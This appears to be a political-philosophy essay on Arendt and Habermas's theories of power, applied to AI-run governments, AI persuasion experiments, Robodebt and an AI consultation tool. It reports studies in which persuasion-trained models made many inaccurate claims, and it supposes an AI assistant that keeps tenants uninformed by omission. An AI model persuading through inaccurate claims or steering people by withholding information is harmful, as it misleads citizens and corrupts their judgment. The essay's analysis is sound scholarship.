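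Arendt's texts contain evidence for and against Habermas's reading. She wrote that no other human activity needs speech as much as action does, which supports him. But in the English text of *On Violence*, power is the ability "to act in concert", with no mention of agreement. Freddo notes that in the German edition it becomes an ability to join with others and act in agreement with them. Habermas quoted the German, where his reading looks much more natural. Freddo also thinks nobody would arrive at that reading from *On Violence* without the chapter on action in *The Human Condition*. Luban seems right that Habermas narrowed the concept, though Arendt's own German text was already closer to his reading.

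Habermas also says that power in Arendt's sense is an end in itself, which would leave little room for using it to get anything else. Kohn replies with a passage from *On Revolution* in which, in his Spanish translation, people gather to achieve something in common. The English supports him less, because in it they join together only "for the purpose of action". Arendt is clearer in *On Violence*, where she says that governments "employ their power to achieve prescribed goals" and that power is what enables a group to think in terms of means and ends at all. She therefore recognized that governments use power, but denied that its uses could explain what it is.

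James Knauer developed this reply in *Motive and Goal in Hannah Arendt's Concept of Political Action* (1980). He argued that Arendt never excluded goals and motives from action. She held that they are only part of its meaning, because an action also expresses a principle, such as love of equality, which people cannot achieve once and for all as they can a goal.

A strike can be communicative and strategic at once. The workers act communicatively when they persuade one another that their pay is unfair and rely on one another to stay out. They act strategically towards their employer by choosing the week before Christmas, when a stoppage will cost it most. On Knauer's reading, Arendt can count all of this as action in concert. But the example also helps Habermas, because "in concert" describes only how the strikers deal with one another. It does not explain why they chose December, or why some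 strikes succeed and others fail.

### Contest inside politics

On the contest for power itself, Kenney also replies that Arendt's politics was never simply cooperative. She took from the Greeks the idea that citizens compete to distinguish themselves in front of their equals, and she called courage the political virtue par excellence. On this reading, struggle belongs to politics as long as the people in it reveal who they are through speech and deeds and start something new. A party leader who fights an election by arguing in public would be engaged in this kind of struggle, but one who wins it by moving polling stations away from opposition voters would not.

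Kenney concedes that purely strategic activity falls outside what Arendt called political. He thinks she had good reason to exclude it, because strategy treats other people as objects that happen to have wills. But he adds that real politics mixes strategy with political action in her sense, and he takes her warning against watertight compartments to apply to all her distinctions.

This comes close to conceding Habermas's point. He asked whether Arendt's concept could describe politics as it is practiced, and Kenney answers that it describes one part of politics. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "political" should cover everything politicians do or only the part Arendt valued. That choice matters less than whether someone with only Arendt's vocabulary can describe the other parts.

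Arendt's account of May 1968 suggests that she could describe strategic ways of gaining power but had no term for them. She says de Gaulle won the generals' support by making concessions. Habermas would class this as strategic action, yet it restored a good deal of power as Arendt defines it. The case is awkward for both of them. Habermas can ask where such a bargain fits in a theory of acting in concert, while Arendt could answer that it left the government with more support than before, even though nobody had persuaded anyone to share a conviction.

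Kenney's last reply is that Habermas later adopted Arendt's view. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas treated strategic action as a kind of teleological action, meaning action that pursues a goal by suitable means. Kenney takes this to be the classification for which Habermas had blamed Arendt in 1976. The two classifications match only partly, because the same book also sorts actions by whether they involve other people, which groups strategic action with communicative action and separates both from actions like patching a tyre. The 1976 objection required only that strategy be a way of dealing with people, and so something that can belong to politics. Even if Habermas had changed his mind, that would not show that he was wrong in 1976.

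Kohn asks what communicative power a tyrant could have if communicative and instrumental power are parts of the same thing. Habermas's answer is that a tyrant can use power he did not generate. A general who seizes the presidency, for example, takes over an office that other people created and that officials are used to obeying. He can use its power at least until they stop regarding the office as binding. Arendt came close to this view when she wrote, in a notebook entry that Kohn quotes, that all rule rests on power and needs coercion to keep that power in existence. She did not include this idea in her published definitions.

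Habermas's objection is sound only in a narrower form than he first gave it. Arendt did not think that all strategy was violence, and she knew that governments use power for their own ends. But her definition covers how power arises and collapses, and largely leaves out how people hold and use it in between.

### A party that governs through AI agents

That gap matters for the dissolution argument, whose definition premise holds that power exists only where people act in concert. Suppose a new party holds meetings in every town for two years. Its members agree on a programme through debate, three hundred thousand of them go door to door, and the party wins a fair election with 55 per cent of the vote. Once in office, it hands the work over to AI agents, which draft the regulations, assess the taxes and answer the lawsuits. Other agents plan the party's tactics, working out which opposition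 politicians would accept a deal and when to announce bad news. The members are no longer needed, the local branches close, and after a few years hardly anyone goes to a meeting.

For Habermas, the members generated power during those two years of meetings. The election was a strategic contest, which the party won. Since then the party has been using power and defending its hold on it, with AI agents doing most of the work. Habermas can say that the party still has the power of its office, even though nobody is generating power any more, because the office rests on a constitution that most people still recognize. The party had that power when human officials drafted the regulations, and it does not lose it by replacing those officials.

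If Habermas is right, the definition premise is true of how power begins but false of how people hold and use it. AI that replaces the cooperation of clerks and campaign staff then changes who does the governing, but the government may still exercise power. Strategic work may be especially easy to hand over to AI, because an agent that plans a campaign has to predict what people will do but does not have to share a conviction with them.

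Arendt could resist this description because, in her view, promises keep power in existence between meetings. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) adds that such an arrangement stays flexible in a way that a stockpile of power would not be. On this account, the party still has power because people are keeping their promise to abide by elections, and there is no need for a separate concept of power in use.

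But this defence of Arendt does not save the dissolution argument. Suppose voters never meet, and do no more than pay their taxes and accept the result. If they still count as acting in concert, the automated government has power in Arendt's own sense. If they don't, then either, as Habermas thought, its power does not consist of people acting in concert, or it has no power at all, even though a majority elected it and nearly everyone accepts its right to govern. Someone could insist that it has none. That would preserve the premise, but "power" would then mean something that many ordinary governments lack between elections.

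Habermas's objection still leaves power dependent on people. Suppose that in its fifth year the party learns from its agents that it is going to lose, and cancels the election. Most citizens then stop regarding its orders as binding. The agents can still collect taxes by freezing bank accounts, and police robots can still clear the streets. Habermas would call this force and deny that it could generate legitimate power, and Arendt would call the robots' part in it violence. They differ over the years before the cancelled election, when people no longer met but still accepted the government.

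The number of years depends on how quickly people withdraw their recognition after they stop taking part, which Habermas does not estimate in his essay. A party whose agents also decided what news people saw might keep that recognition for a very long time without anyone getting a fair chance to reconsider it.

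## Habermas's second objection: consent produced by structural violence

Habermas also thought Arendt could not distinguish support that people give freely from support that rests on a shared illusion. He raised this near the end of his 1976 essay, after his objection about strategic action, which concerns how politicians compete for power that citizens have already generated. The second objection is more fundamental because an illusion can affect citizens while they are still forming the convictions on which their power depends.

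To Habermas, Arendt seemed right that rulers borrow their power from others, because a regime does not last unless people recognize it as legitimate. Yet many regimes have lasted for generations without the kind of public discussion she had in mind. Few hereditary kings let their peasants debate the monarchy, but many of those peasants still thought it legitimate. Habermas concluded that something in the institutions must be producing the recognition without the discussion, and he called it structural violence.

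### How an illusion becomes power

In his essay, Habermas uses "structural violence" to mean barriers built into institutions that keep people from forming convictions freely. These barriers do not look like violence, and the people subject to them neither notice them nor feel any pressure.

Suppose a mining company owns a town's only newspaper, pays its only doctor and rents out its only hall. The newspaper never mentions dust, the doctor blames the miners' coughs on the damp valley air, and nobody thinks to call a meeting. The miners sincerely believe the mine is harmless, so they elect a council friendly to the company, pay the council's taxes and turn out in force when outsiders try to close the mine. A few years later, the council evicts the families who have become too ill to pay their rent.

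The miners acted in concert, so the council has power in Arendt's sense. Habermas agrees that this power is real, even though the belief behind it is false. But once the miners have built that power into an institution, others can use it against them. Habermas used the term "ideologies" for illusions that carry the authority of common convictions. He offered his account as a realistic version of Arendt's, in which people still generate power by talking to one another but may do so under conditions that mislead them.

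Nobody in the town has to lie. The doctor may believe what he tells his patients, and the editor may think the dust isn't worth a story. Structural violence differs in this way from the case of the car seller who invents another buyer, because the seller knows the truth and hides it. Lukes had described something similar in 1974 as the third dimension of power, in which the powerful shape what other people want.

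Kenney blurs the idea by quoting the capacity to prevent others from perceiving their interests as Habermas's new definition of violence. Habermas used those words a few pages earlier, about rivals competing for office, and the German phrase (*Interessen wahrnehmen*) usually means looking after one's interests rather than noticing them. Unlike a party that loses an election to a cleverer rival and knows it has lost, the miners do not know that there was anything to fight over.

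### Galtung's wider notion

The term "structural violence" is better known from Johan Galtung, the Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), he counted as violence whatever keeps people's physical and mental condition below what it could be. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis is violence today, when medicine can prevent it, but was not in the eighteenth century, when nobody could. The violence is structural when no particular person commits it. A society in which a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance is structurally violent, whereas one husband who beats his wife commits personal violence.

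In the mining town, Galtung would call the miners' lung disease structural violence if the company could afford ventilation, even if every miner knew the cause and protested daily. Habermas would consider what the miners are able to find out and discuss. If they knew about the dust, debated it openly and chose to keep the mine running for the wages, he would have no ground for calling their support a product of structural violence, although they would be just as ill.

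Kenney cites the economist Kenneth Boulding when he says that attempts to give structural violence a theoretical basis have failed, and adds that Habermas's version is no better. In *Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung* (1977), Boulding objected that poverty and violence arise in different ways, so calling them by one name makes both harder to explain. Habermas did not classify poverty as violence, so the objection applies to him only in a weaker form, as a complaint that a newspaper's silence and a police beating also have little in common.

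### The standard Habermas wanted

Habermas needed a way to distinguish the miners' conviction from a sound one. Without it, anyone could dismiss support for a policy they disliked as the product of hidden violence.

To solve this, Habermas argues that when people call a rule right, they claim that there are good reasons for it, and others can ask for those reasons and reject them. A conviction is then sound if its holders could defend it, in a discussion without barriers, to everyone it affects. The miners' conviction fails this test because they would give it up after one conversation with an independent doctor.

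Habermas thought Arendt could not use this solution because she separated truth from opinion too sharply. She held that politics depends on opinions, which are never self-evident, and that people form them by considering a question from many points of view, including those of people who are absent. Habermas replied that considering a question this way already tests whether a view could hold for everyone, and so is a kind of argument. He believed she missed this only because she had an outdated idea of knowledge as resting on final certainties.

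Critics of Habermas have long feared that such a standard would let a majority impose its agreement on everyone else. Barreyro, in *The purest form of communicative power* (2018), thinks they misunderstand its purpose. The standard applies to dissenters' convictions as well as the majority's, and it favours neither agreement nor disagreement as such. Habermas wants to be able to distinguish a lone miner who blames the dust from one who blames witches, though both dissent from the town.

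The standard is hard to apply, however, because it asks what people would think after a discussion that has not taken place. The miners' case is easy because the answer comes from medicine. It is much harder to know what a nation would think of its monarchy or its property laws if every barrier to discussion disappeared, and people who claim to know usually assume that everyone would come to share their own view.

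### Can anyone detect it?

Kenney asks why anyone should call something violence if it does not appear as violence, and how anyone could detect it if it operates unnoticed. He also asks whether communication is ever free of blocks, and whether Habermas means that violence produces every illusion.

He is right about the name, because Habermas's usage blurs the distinctions Arendt drew between ways of getting people to comply. But a different name would not change the miners' situation.

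His point about detection is weaker. An outsider may easily notice what the miners miss, by comparing the town with a similar one that has an independent newspaper, or by watching what the miners say after a second doctor arrives. People drank from lead pipes for centuries without noticing the harm, and researchers eventually found it by comparing people who did with people who didn't. The essay gives blocked communication as the only sign of structural violence and doesn't explain how to recognize a block, so Kenney's complaint about it is fair, but the complaint doesn't show that nobody could recognize one.

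To show that the conviction is an illusion, an investigator would have to prove both that something kept a subject out of discussion and that people changed their minds once they could discuss it. The first alone would not settle the question, because the miners needed the work and might have backed the council even if they had been free to discuss the subject.

Kenney has a better argument against the claim that only structural violence can explain how regimes last without public agreement. He argues that a government needs only more organized support than any rival has, so it can last by keeping rivals weak. It can, for instance, close newspapers, ban meetings and use limited violence against groups that form anyway. His example is Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since 1973 and, by Kenney's figure, still won 45 per cent of the vote when he lost the 1988 plebiscite. Kenney suspects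 that long-lived regimes often have more popular support than their opponents like to admit.

This gives Arendt an explanation of durable rule that requires no illusions, so Habermas was wrong to present his explanation as the only one. But it leaves his question about the supporters open. Chileans who voted for Pinochet had lived for fifteen years under a government that restricted what they could read and say. Some of them would surely have supported him anyway, but we cannot tell how many from the vote count.

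### Opinion and truth

Critics of Habermas's search for a standard also objected that he had misunderstood what Arendt meant by politics. The political theorist Margaret Canovan argued in *A Case of Distorted Communication* (1983) that he had read his own ideal of rational agreement into Arendt, who expected people to go on disagreeing. Verovsek places her article among those that set Arendt's politics of contest against Habermas's more rationalistic theory. *Towards an Analytic of Violence* cites the political theorist Dana Villa for the similar point that Arendt did not hold the consensus model Habermas attributes to her.

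Kenney uses this to defend Arendt against the charge that she has no answer to ideology. In Arendt's account of totalitarianism, an ideology is a single opinion whose holders claim to know the hidden laws of history. Because it explains everything and follows logically from its own premises, no experience can refute it. To put an ideology into practice, a movement must first reduce facts to matters of opinion, so that nothing can contradict the ideology, and then declare one opinion to be the truth. On this view, people are protected by holding many different opinions and continuing to argue about them. Kenney warns that a standard for sorting true convictions from false ones could itself become an ideology, and that even a good standard would be useless unless other people accepted it.

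Habermas proposed testing convictions through more discussion, which anyone can reopen, so the warning is not decisive against him, as it would be if he had proposed a list of correct convictions. His test is close to Arendt's own view. In *On Revolution* she wrote that people form opinions only through open discussion and public debate, and that without the chance to do so they have only moods. Habermas had quoted this passage with approval ten years earlier, in his review of the book. Arendt could therefore criticize the miners' support, because nobody in the town had ever debated the dust.

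She also had a standard for facts. In *Truth and Politics* (1967), she called freedom of opinion "a farce unless factual information is guaranteed". The miners are mistaken about a fact, so Arendt could say without relying on Habermas that their support rests on misinformation.

Arendt's position is weaker when the shared mistake is not about facts. Everyone in the town, women included, might think that women should not sit on the council, even though nobody has misreported anything. The townspeople might argue freely about taxes and the price of coal but never about the exclusion of women, because nobody regards it as a question. Arendt could say that they have never formed an opinion about it. To say that they are wrong, she would need to hold, as Habermas did, that some answers to practical questions are better supported than others.

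Canovan and Kenney therefore show that Arendt did not rest power on agreement about the truth, and that she had a better defence against ideology than Habermas claimed. But they do not show that variety of opinion is enough of a defence, because people can disagree about a great deal while sharing the assumption that harms them most.

### Promise and contract

Habermas ended his essay by accusing Arendt of retreating to the contract theory of the natural-law tradition, in which free and equal individuals create a state by agreeing to one. He said that because she could not base power on well-founded convictions, she based it on people's ability to make and keep promises. He thought she trusted the venerable idea of a contract more than her own idea of people acting through speech.

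Kenney's answer draws on *On Revolution*, where Arendt distinguishes two contracts that political theorists had treated as one. In the contract between a people and its ruler, which she considered a fiction, each person gives up power to a government and consents to its rule. In the mutual contract, people bind themselves to one another as equals and so gain power. She thought the settlers of colonial America had actually made mutual contracts, through limited promises that served particular purposes and had to be continually renewed. Arendt criticized the contract with a ruler, and Kenney notes that Habermas's discussion of natural law takes its examples from Hobbes, Locke, Paine and Rousseau, whose ideas of contract Arendt had rejected.

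Kohn defends Arendt on the same point but describes promising differently. He holds that people in Arendt's account promise because reasons have fully convinced them, and that they can do so only in public spaces free of distorted communication. This reading makes her a forerunner of Habermas. Kenney holds that people who promise need not share a will or a conviction. They keep their different opinions and agree on something specific. Kenney's reading fits Arendt's texts better, because a promise is most useful between people who do not expect to go on agreeing.

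So Habermas was wrong to say that Arendt fell back on the natural-law contract. But her account of promising does not answer his objection, because people can also make promises under an illusion. If the miners promised one another to defend the mine, they would keep that promise more reliably than they would follow a passing opinion, so their power would last longer, but it would be no freer. Kohn's version avoids this difficulty only by requiring undistorted communication from the start, which is the condition Habermas said Arendt needed.

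Brunkhorst thinks Arendt overcame the strict dualism of power and violence in *On Revolution* by adding a structural concept to her theory of action, without acknowledging the change. If he is right, she had less reason to resist Habermas than either of them supposed. Once she accepted that a constitution can sustain people's power while they are busy with other things, she could hardly rule out that other institutions undermine it unnoticed.

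### "Hidden persuaders"

In *On Violence*, Arendt said that physical coercion, torture and starvation can manipulate people, and that "deliberate, organized misinformation" can form their opinions arbitrarily. But she denied that "hidden persuaders", television, advertising or any other psychological means could do so in a free society. *The Hidden Persuaders* was Vance Packard's 1957 bestseller about the psychology of advertising.

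Arendt's evidence was the student movement. Its members had grown up with advertising and with social theories in which everyone fights for a larger share of the pie, yet they rebelled for moral reasons. She also told of a National Guardsman in Berkeley who threw down his weapon during the violence over People's Park and shouted that he could not stand it any more. The authorities sent him for a psychiatric examination, which found "suppressed aggressions". She thought this showed how absurd theories of manipulation become when someone simply changes his mind.

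The students' example proves that such manipulation is not total, but not that it fails with most people. Arendt noted that the Western student rebels met open hostility outside the universities whenever they used violence. Her denial also covers only free societies, so Habermas could accept it and still ask whether a society in which some subjects never come up is free in the relevant sense.

### Persuasion by conversational AI

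Arendt was writing about television and advertisements. Conversational AI, unlike these, can reply to people, and large experiments have since measured how much it changes their political opinions.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), covered almost 77,000 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions roughly 40 per cent more than a short message written by the same model. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, opinions shifted by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month after talking with GPT-4o,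 participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

What made the models persuasive bears directly on Arendt's claim. Tailoring arguments to the individual, the method most like a hidden persuader, added little. Further training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, largely because the models made more factual claims in each conversation. These methods also made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive configuration, nearly a third of the checkable claims were inaccurate.

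In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real election campaigns. They randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the model that backed Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, in 2025, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

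These results support Arendt more than one might expect. Psychological tricks did little to persuade people, while information did a lot, and she had always said that misinformation could form opinions. But she wrote of "organized" misinformation, as if someone had to plan it. The British experiment suggests that a company could produce misinformation by accident, just by training a model to persuade. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

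Neither experiment tested Habermas's idea, because structural violence keeps speakers and subjects out of discussion for years, and the experiments only added one speaker for a few minutes. A voter who changes her mind because a model gave her a true and relevant fact about a candidate's tax plan has learned something, and Habermas would count that as discussion working as it should. The campaign that runs the model may be acting strategically, since it chose its side in advance and will use whatever argument succeeds. But the voter can still check the fact and look for arguments on the other side. Communication would be blocked if those arguments never reached her.

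In a closer test, researchers would give two groups AI assistants for a year and have one group's assistants steer away from a local issue without saying anything false. They could then see whether the groups' views came to differ, whether anyone noticed, and whether the difference disappeared after the assistants began to discuss the issue. This would also answer part of Kenney's complaint by giving "blocked communication" a measurable meaning.

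### Cooperation without freedom

The dissolution argument holds that AI takes away something valuable when it replaces the people rulers depended on. Habermas's objection makes that loss harder to judge. If the company replaced its miners with robots and the council its clerks with software, the town's cooperation would no longer matter. But that cooperation had rested on an illusion and had helped to evict the sick. It was power in Arendt's sense, yet the miners had never been able to use it for themselves.

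They would still lose a chance of influence later. Support that rests on an illusion can collapse once people see through it, so a company that needs miners has to worry that an honest doctor will tell them about the dust. If robots worked the mine and software ran the town hall, the company would have little to fear from miners who learned the truth. The company's dependence on the miners was therefore worth more to them than their actual influence suggests, and automation could remove it just as they became able to use it.

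Rulers can also use AI to keep people cooperating instead of replacing them, a possibility the substitution premise leaves out. Suppose four thousand tenants in a city have damp flats, and each complains to the housing department's AI assistant. It answers each tenant politely and correctly, books a visit and explains the ventilation rules, but never mentions the other 3,999 complaints. Each tenant concludes that the problem is one bad wall, keeps paying rent and votes for the same council as before.

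The assistant has not lied and has replaced very little human labour. A clerk filing the complaints might have mentioned that the whole estate was damp, and the tenants might have met in the waiting room. Unlike the isolated subjects of Montesquieu's tyrant, these tenants fear no one and are free to organize, but they do not know they have a reason to.

By the definition premise, the council has as much power as ever because its citizens still support it, so the dissolution argument fails on this point. Habermas would say the council now has the kind of power that worried him, because the tenants formed their view of it without the one piece of information that might have changed it. The effect premise also looks different here, because the tenants' ability to act together has weakened while the council still depends on their rent and votes. Replacement therefore cannot be the cause. A tenant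 could begin to restore that ability by talking to a few neighbours.

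## Habermas's later division between communicative and administrative power

Habermas returned to Arendt's concept of power in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a book on law and democracy. In 1976 he had complained that she explained how citizens generate power but not how politicians compete for it or how governments use it. In the later book, he uses separate terms for these activities and describes how law connects them.

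In between, in *The Theory of Communicative Action*, he instead treated power as a medium that steers the state, much as money steers the economy, as Palazi and Pacheco e Zan show in *Distinção do conceito de poder na obra de Jürgen Habermas* (2021). A tax office could run on commands that its staff neither discussed nor agreed with, and citizens could at most hope to keep such systems from taking over the rest of their lives. Baxter (2002), in *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law*, objects that this model made radical democracy "literally inconceivable". Citizens could resist the administration but had no way to direct it. In his 1992 book, Habermas tried to show how citizens could direct the administration.

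### Three kinds of power

Communicative power is the power citizens generate through free public discussion, and Habermas holds that all political power derives from it. Administrative power is the state's capacity to carry out and enforce decisions. Social power is the ability of organized interests to prevail, whether or not they have convinced anyone. In a passage that appears in *Is democracy possible today?*, Habermas defines social power as an actor's chances of asserting his own will even against opposition. This is very close to Weber's definition of *Macht*, which Habermas keeps as an account of one kind of power, although Arendt had rejected it as an account of power in general.

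Suppose home-care companies do not pay carers for the time spent driving between clients. If the carers and the wider public come to agree that this is unfair, they have communicative power. The companies have social power if they can get a minister to drop the matter by threatening to pull out of poor districts. An inspectorate that later fines companies for the unpaid hours uses administrative power.

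With this division, Habermas can say that the inspectorate is using administrative power even when people no longer act in concert about carers' pay. He can still ask, as Arendt would have, where the inspectorate got the authority to use that power.

### How discussion becomes law and law directs officials

The carers' complaint must pass through several stages before an inspector can act on it. It begins in what Habermas calls the informal public sphere, the open network of conversations, newspapers, meetings and associations where people discuss common problems. Nobody there can make a binding decision, which Habermas thinks is partly an advantage because it leaves people freer to take up new problems. He compares the network to a warning system with sensors all over society. A carer adding up her hours in a car park will notice the problem long before the ministry does.

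Associations then turn scattered complaints into a claim. A union collects payslips, a newspaper prints them, the companies reply that paying for travel would bankrupt them, and people argue about who is right. The result is public opinion in Habermas's sense, which is more than an average of what individuals think. Baxter explains that Habermas accepts a poll as a reflection of public opinion only if a focused public debate has come first.

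Political parties take up the claim, fight an election over it and debate a bill in parliament. Habermas calls such procedures sluices, because opinions from outside must pass through them before they can become decisions. Members of parliament may argue about what is fair, what sort of country they want or what will work. They may also bargain, so strategic action has a recognized place in lawmaking as long as fair procedures govern it. In Habermas's view, the resulting law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a legally organized process of discussion.

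The law authorizes the inspectorate to demand records and impose fines, and limits it to those purposes. Habermas calls law a transformer because it turns a complaint such as "that isn't fair" into a rule an office can apply, here a statute that counts driving as working time. Law should also keep social power out of the administration, so that a company cannot get its fine cancelled by ringing the minister. Courts settle disputes about what the statute allows, and carers who still go unpaid can start the process again.

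Flynn found that Habermas never settles when communicative power arises in this sequence. In some passages, citizens generate it whenever discussion leads them to a shared political conviction. In others, they have only influence until parliament turns their opinion into law. Flynn prefers the first, wider reading. Barreyro widens it further and argues that citizens can generate communicative power without the political system and even against it.

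The two readings lead to different conclusions about the dissolution argument. If a government closed parliament and ruled through machines while its citizens went on meeting, then on the narrow reading they would lose their communicative power, because no procedure would remain for turning what they agreed on into law. On Barreyro's reading they would still have it, though they could not use it to direct the state. Barreyro's reading is closer to Arendt, who thought that the Czechoslovaks facing Soviet tanks in 1968 had power.

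Some critics doubt that the process works even while parliament is open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the political theorist William Scheuerman objects that Habermas gives no detail about where or how communicative power turns into administrative power. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that the public's reasons steer political decisions at all. Habermas does name the institutions involved, including elections, parliaments and courts, but naming them does not show that they carry citizens' views into political decisions.

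### Allen's objection

The American philosopher Amy Allen argues that Habermas tries and fails to keep communicative power free of strategic power. Habermas holds that communicative power develops only in "undeformed public spheres", but people enter every discussion with unequal confidence, education and standing. Allen's work on how people become individuals suggests that the problem starts in childhood, when people learn how to give and weigh reasons from adults they depend on and cannot yet question. Unequal power has therefore helped to form the people whose free agreement was supposed to be independent of it.

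Habermas had always admitted that real debates fall short of an ideal, but Allen's objection goes further. Some carers may have grown up believing that looking after people is not really work. They will never ask to be paid for their travel time, so the companies will not need to lobby against it. Habermas had raised a similar worry in 1976, under the name of structural violence, but he thought a discussion without barriers would remove it. If Allen is right, some barriers would remain even then, because they lie in what the participants already believe.

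A defender could begin by noting that Habermas allows bargaining and self-interest into lawmaking, so he does not need every participant to seek the truth selflessly. Flynn also distinguishes an agreement from the force that results from it. For example, carers who have convinced one another feel bound to stand by what they agreed. This sense of obligation is a kind of power, but it comes from the agreement and did not produce it.

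Neither reply deals with upbringing. Barreyro is more helpful here, because she argues that public discussion can dissolve a consensus that rests on ideology. People can learn to reason under unequal conditions and still use that ability to criticize those conditions. Many feminists, for example, learned to argue in families that expected girls to defer, and later attacked that expectation.

This defence concedes that communicative power is a matter of degree and that nobody can certify that a given law came from free discussion alone. Habermas can probably accept this, since he already describes public debate as "more or less" rational. The concession also makes little difference to the argument about AI, because citizens can reopen a decision even in a badly flawed public sphere, provided they can find out about the decision and somebody has to act on what they conclude.

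### Rule by Nobody

Habermas accepts that officials can impose a fine without debating it with the person who pays, as long as they are applying a law that citizens were able to influence. Arendt was much more suspicious of administration. In *On Violence* she added bureaucracy, which she called "rule by Nobody", to the traditional list of governments by one person, by a few and by many. She ranked it as the most tyrannical because tyranny was traditionally defined as government that does not have to account for itself, and in a bureaucracy nobody is responsible. She also thought bureaucracy helped to explain why the protests of the 1960s were so chaotic, since people who cannot tell who is responsible do not know whom to oppose.

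An office full of people can still fit this description if each of them passes the complaint to the next. So software would not create the problem, but it could remove the clerk who might eventually have dealt with the complaint.

Arendt's safeguard is therefore a person who can answer for what the government does, while Habermas's is a law that binds the government. In Australia, a government debt scheme ran for more than four years without either safeguard.

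### Robodebt

Robodebt was simple automation, not modern AI. Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The scheme averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income they had reported, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared earnings unless the person could prove otherwise.

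This method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman has no job for 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and claims benefits. She then earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her annual income is A\$26,000, which averages A\$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count A\$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and would bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

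Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the later inquiry.

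Each debtor received a separate letter and at first had no way of knowing how many others had received one. Volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, to collect people's stories, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016. The government continued the scheme for almost three more years. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, repeatedly struck down debts based on averaging, but each ruling applied only to that case.

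In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. It also conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had raised under the scheme against Deanna Amato, whom Victoria Legal Aid represented. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to The Conversation's *Department of Human Services*, it took activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid together to win this remedy.

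Habermas would see this as a case in which administrative power was no longer constrained by law, and citizens brought it back under the law by public argument. The case also partly answers Scheuerman, because the public's objections reached the administration through identifiable places, such as a legal aid office and a courtroom. Much of the pressure was strategic, since lawyers choose test cases in order to win and a class action threatens a government with financial loss. Allen could fairly say that discussion alone had achieved very little by 2019.

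The Royal Commission, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. SBS reported its finding that the government should have scrapped or drastically changed the scheme in 2017, when it became clear that the scheme was probably illegal. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the people the Commission criticized included Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister before he became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme. A sealed chapter recommended that the authorities consider action against other individuals. The report was also damning about the Commonwealth Ombudsman's Office, which investigates complaints against the government, according to barnoldlaw's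 *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

"Rule by Nobody" therefore describes how Robodebt looked to people who received debt letters better than how the scheme worked. Identifiable people had designed, approved and maintained it. But debtors could not find them, and it took an inquiry with the power to summon witnesses to establish who had done what.

Automation explains only part of this. It removed the staff who used to look into a mismatch before the department raised a debt, and who might have seen from the woman's payslips that she had earned nothing while on benefits. It also let the department make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. But the senior people who remained could have stopped the scheme, and for years they did not.

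### Sorting what citizens write

Governments have since begun to use AI to find out what citizens think. In May 2025 the British government announced the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that its own engineers had built to analyse responses to public consultations. The Scottish government had asked how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and more than 2,000 people had replied. Consult identified the main themes in their answers and sorted them by theme. Officials checked its work, and the British government reported that Consult's results were nearly identical to the officials' own.

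Consult makes no decisions about individuals, so it is far less dangerous than Robodebt. The close match is also reassuring about common themes, but less so about rare ones. If a nurse describes a complication no one else mentions, her answer hardly affects a ranking of themes, but an official who read it might call her. However, an official with 2,000 answers to read may well skim hers, and AI told to look for unusual answers might find it more reliably.

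### What would have to fail

Citizens can direct an automated administration through law just as they can a human one. If parliament changes a benefit rule, software may apply the new rule more faithfully than officials who preferred the old one. So AI that replaces officials need not dissolve communicative power as long as law still binds the administration.

Citizens do lose something else when automation replaces officials. An official can refuse an order she thinks unlawful, as soldiers and police sometimes do. She can also object to her superiors or report that a rule is producing absurd results. Officials have little part in Habermas's model, in which law directs the administration, but enforcing the law depends on them more than the model suggests. If a court declares an automated scheme unlawful, the scheme will keep sending letters until somebody switches it off. In Australia's Robodebt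 case, ministers gave way and their officials carried out the change, so the case provides no evidence of what would happen if a government with an automated benefits system defied the court.

Administration could run without citizens only if the law stopped binding it and people could not make the law binding again. This could begin in the public sphere, if people could no longer find out that a decision about them was one of thousands like it. It could also begin in the administration. Walters argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that American agencies are losing power to implement the law but gaining largely unchecked power to advance policies through the strategic use of information. An agency that shapes public opinion in this way also influences the instructions it is given.

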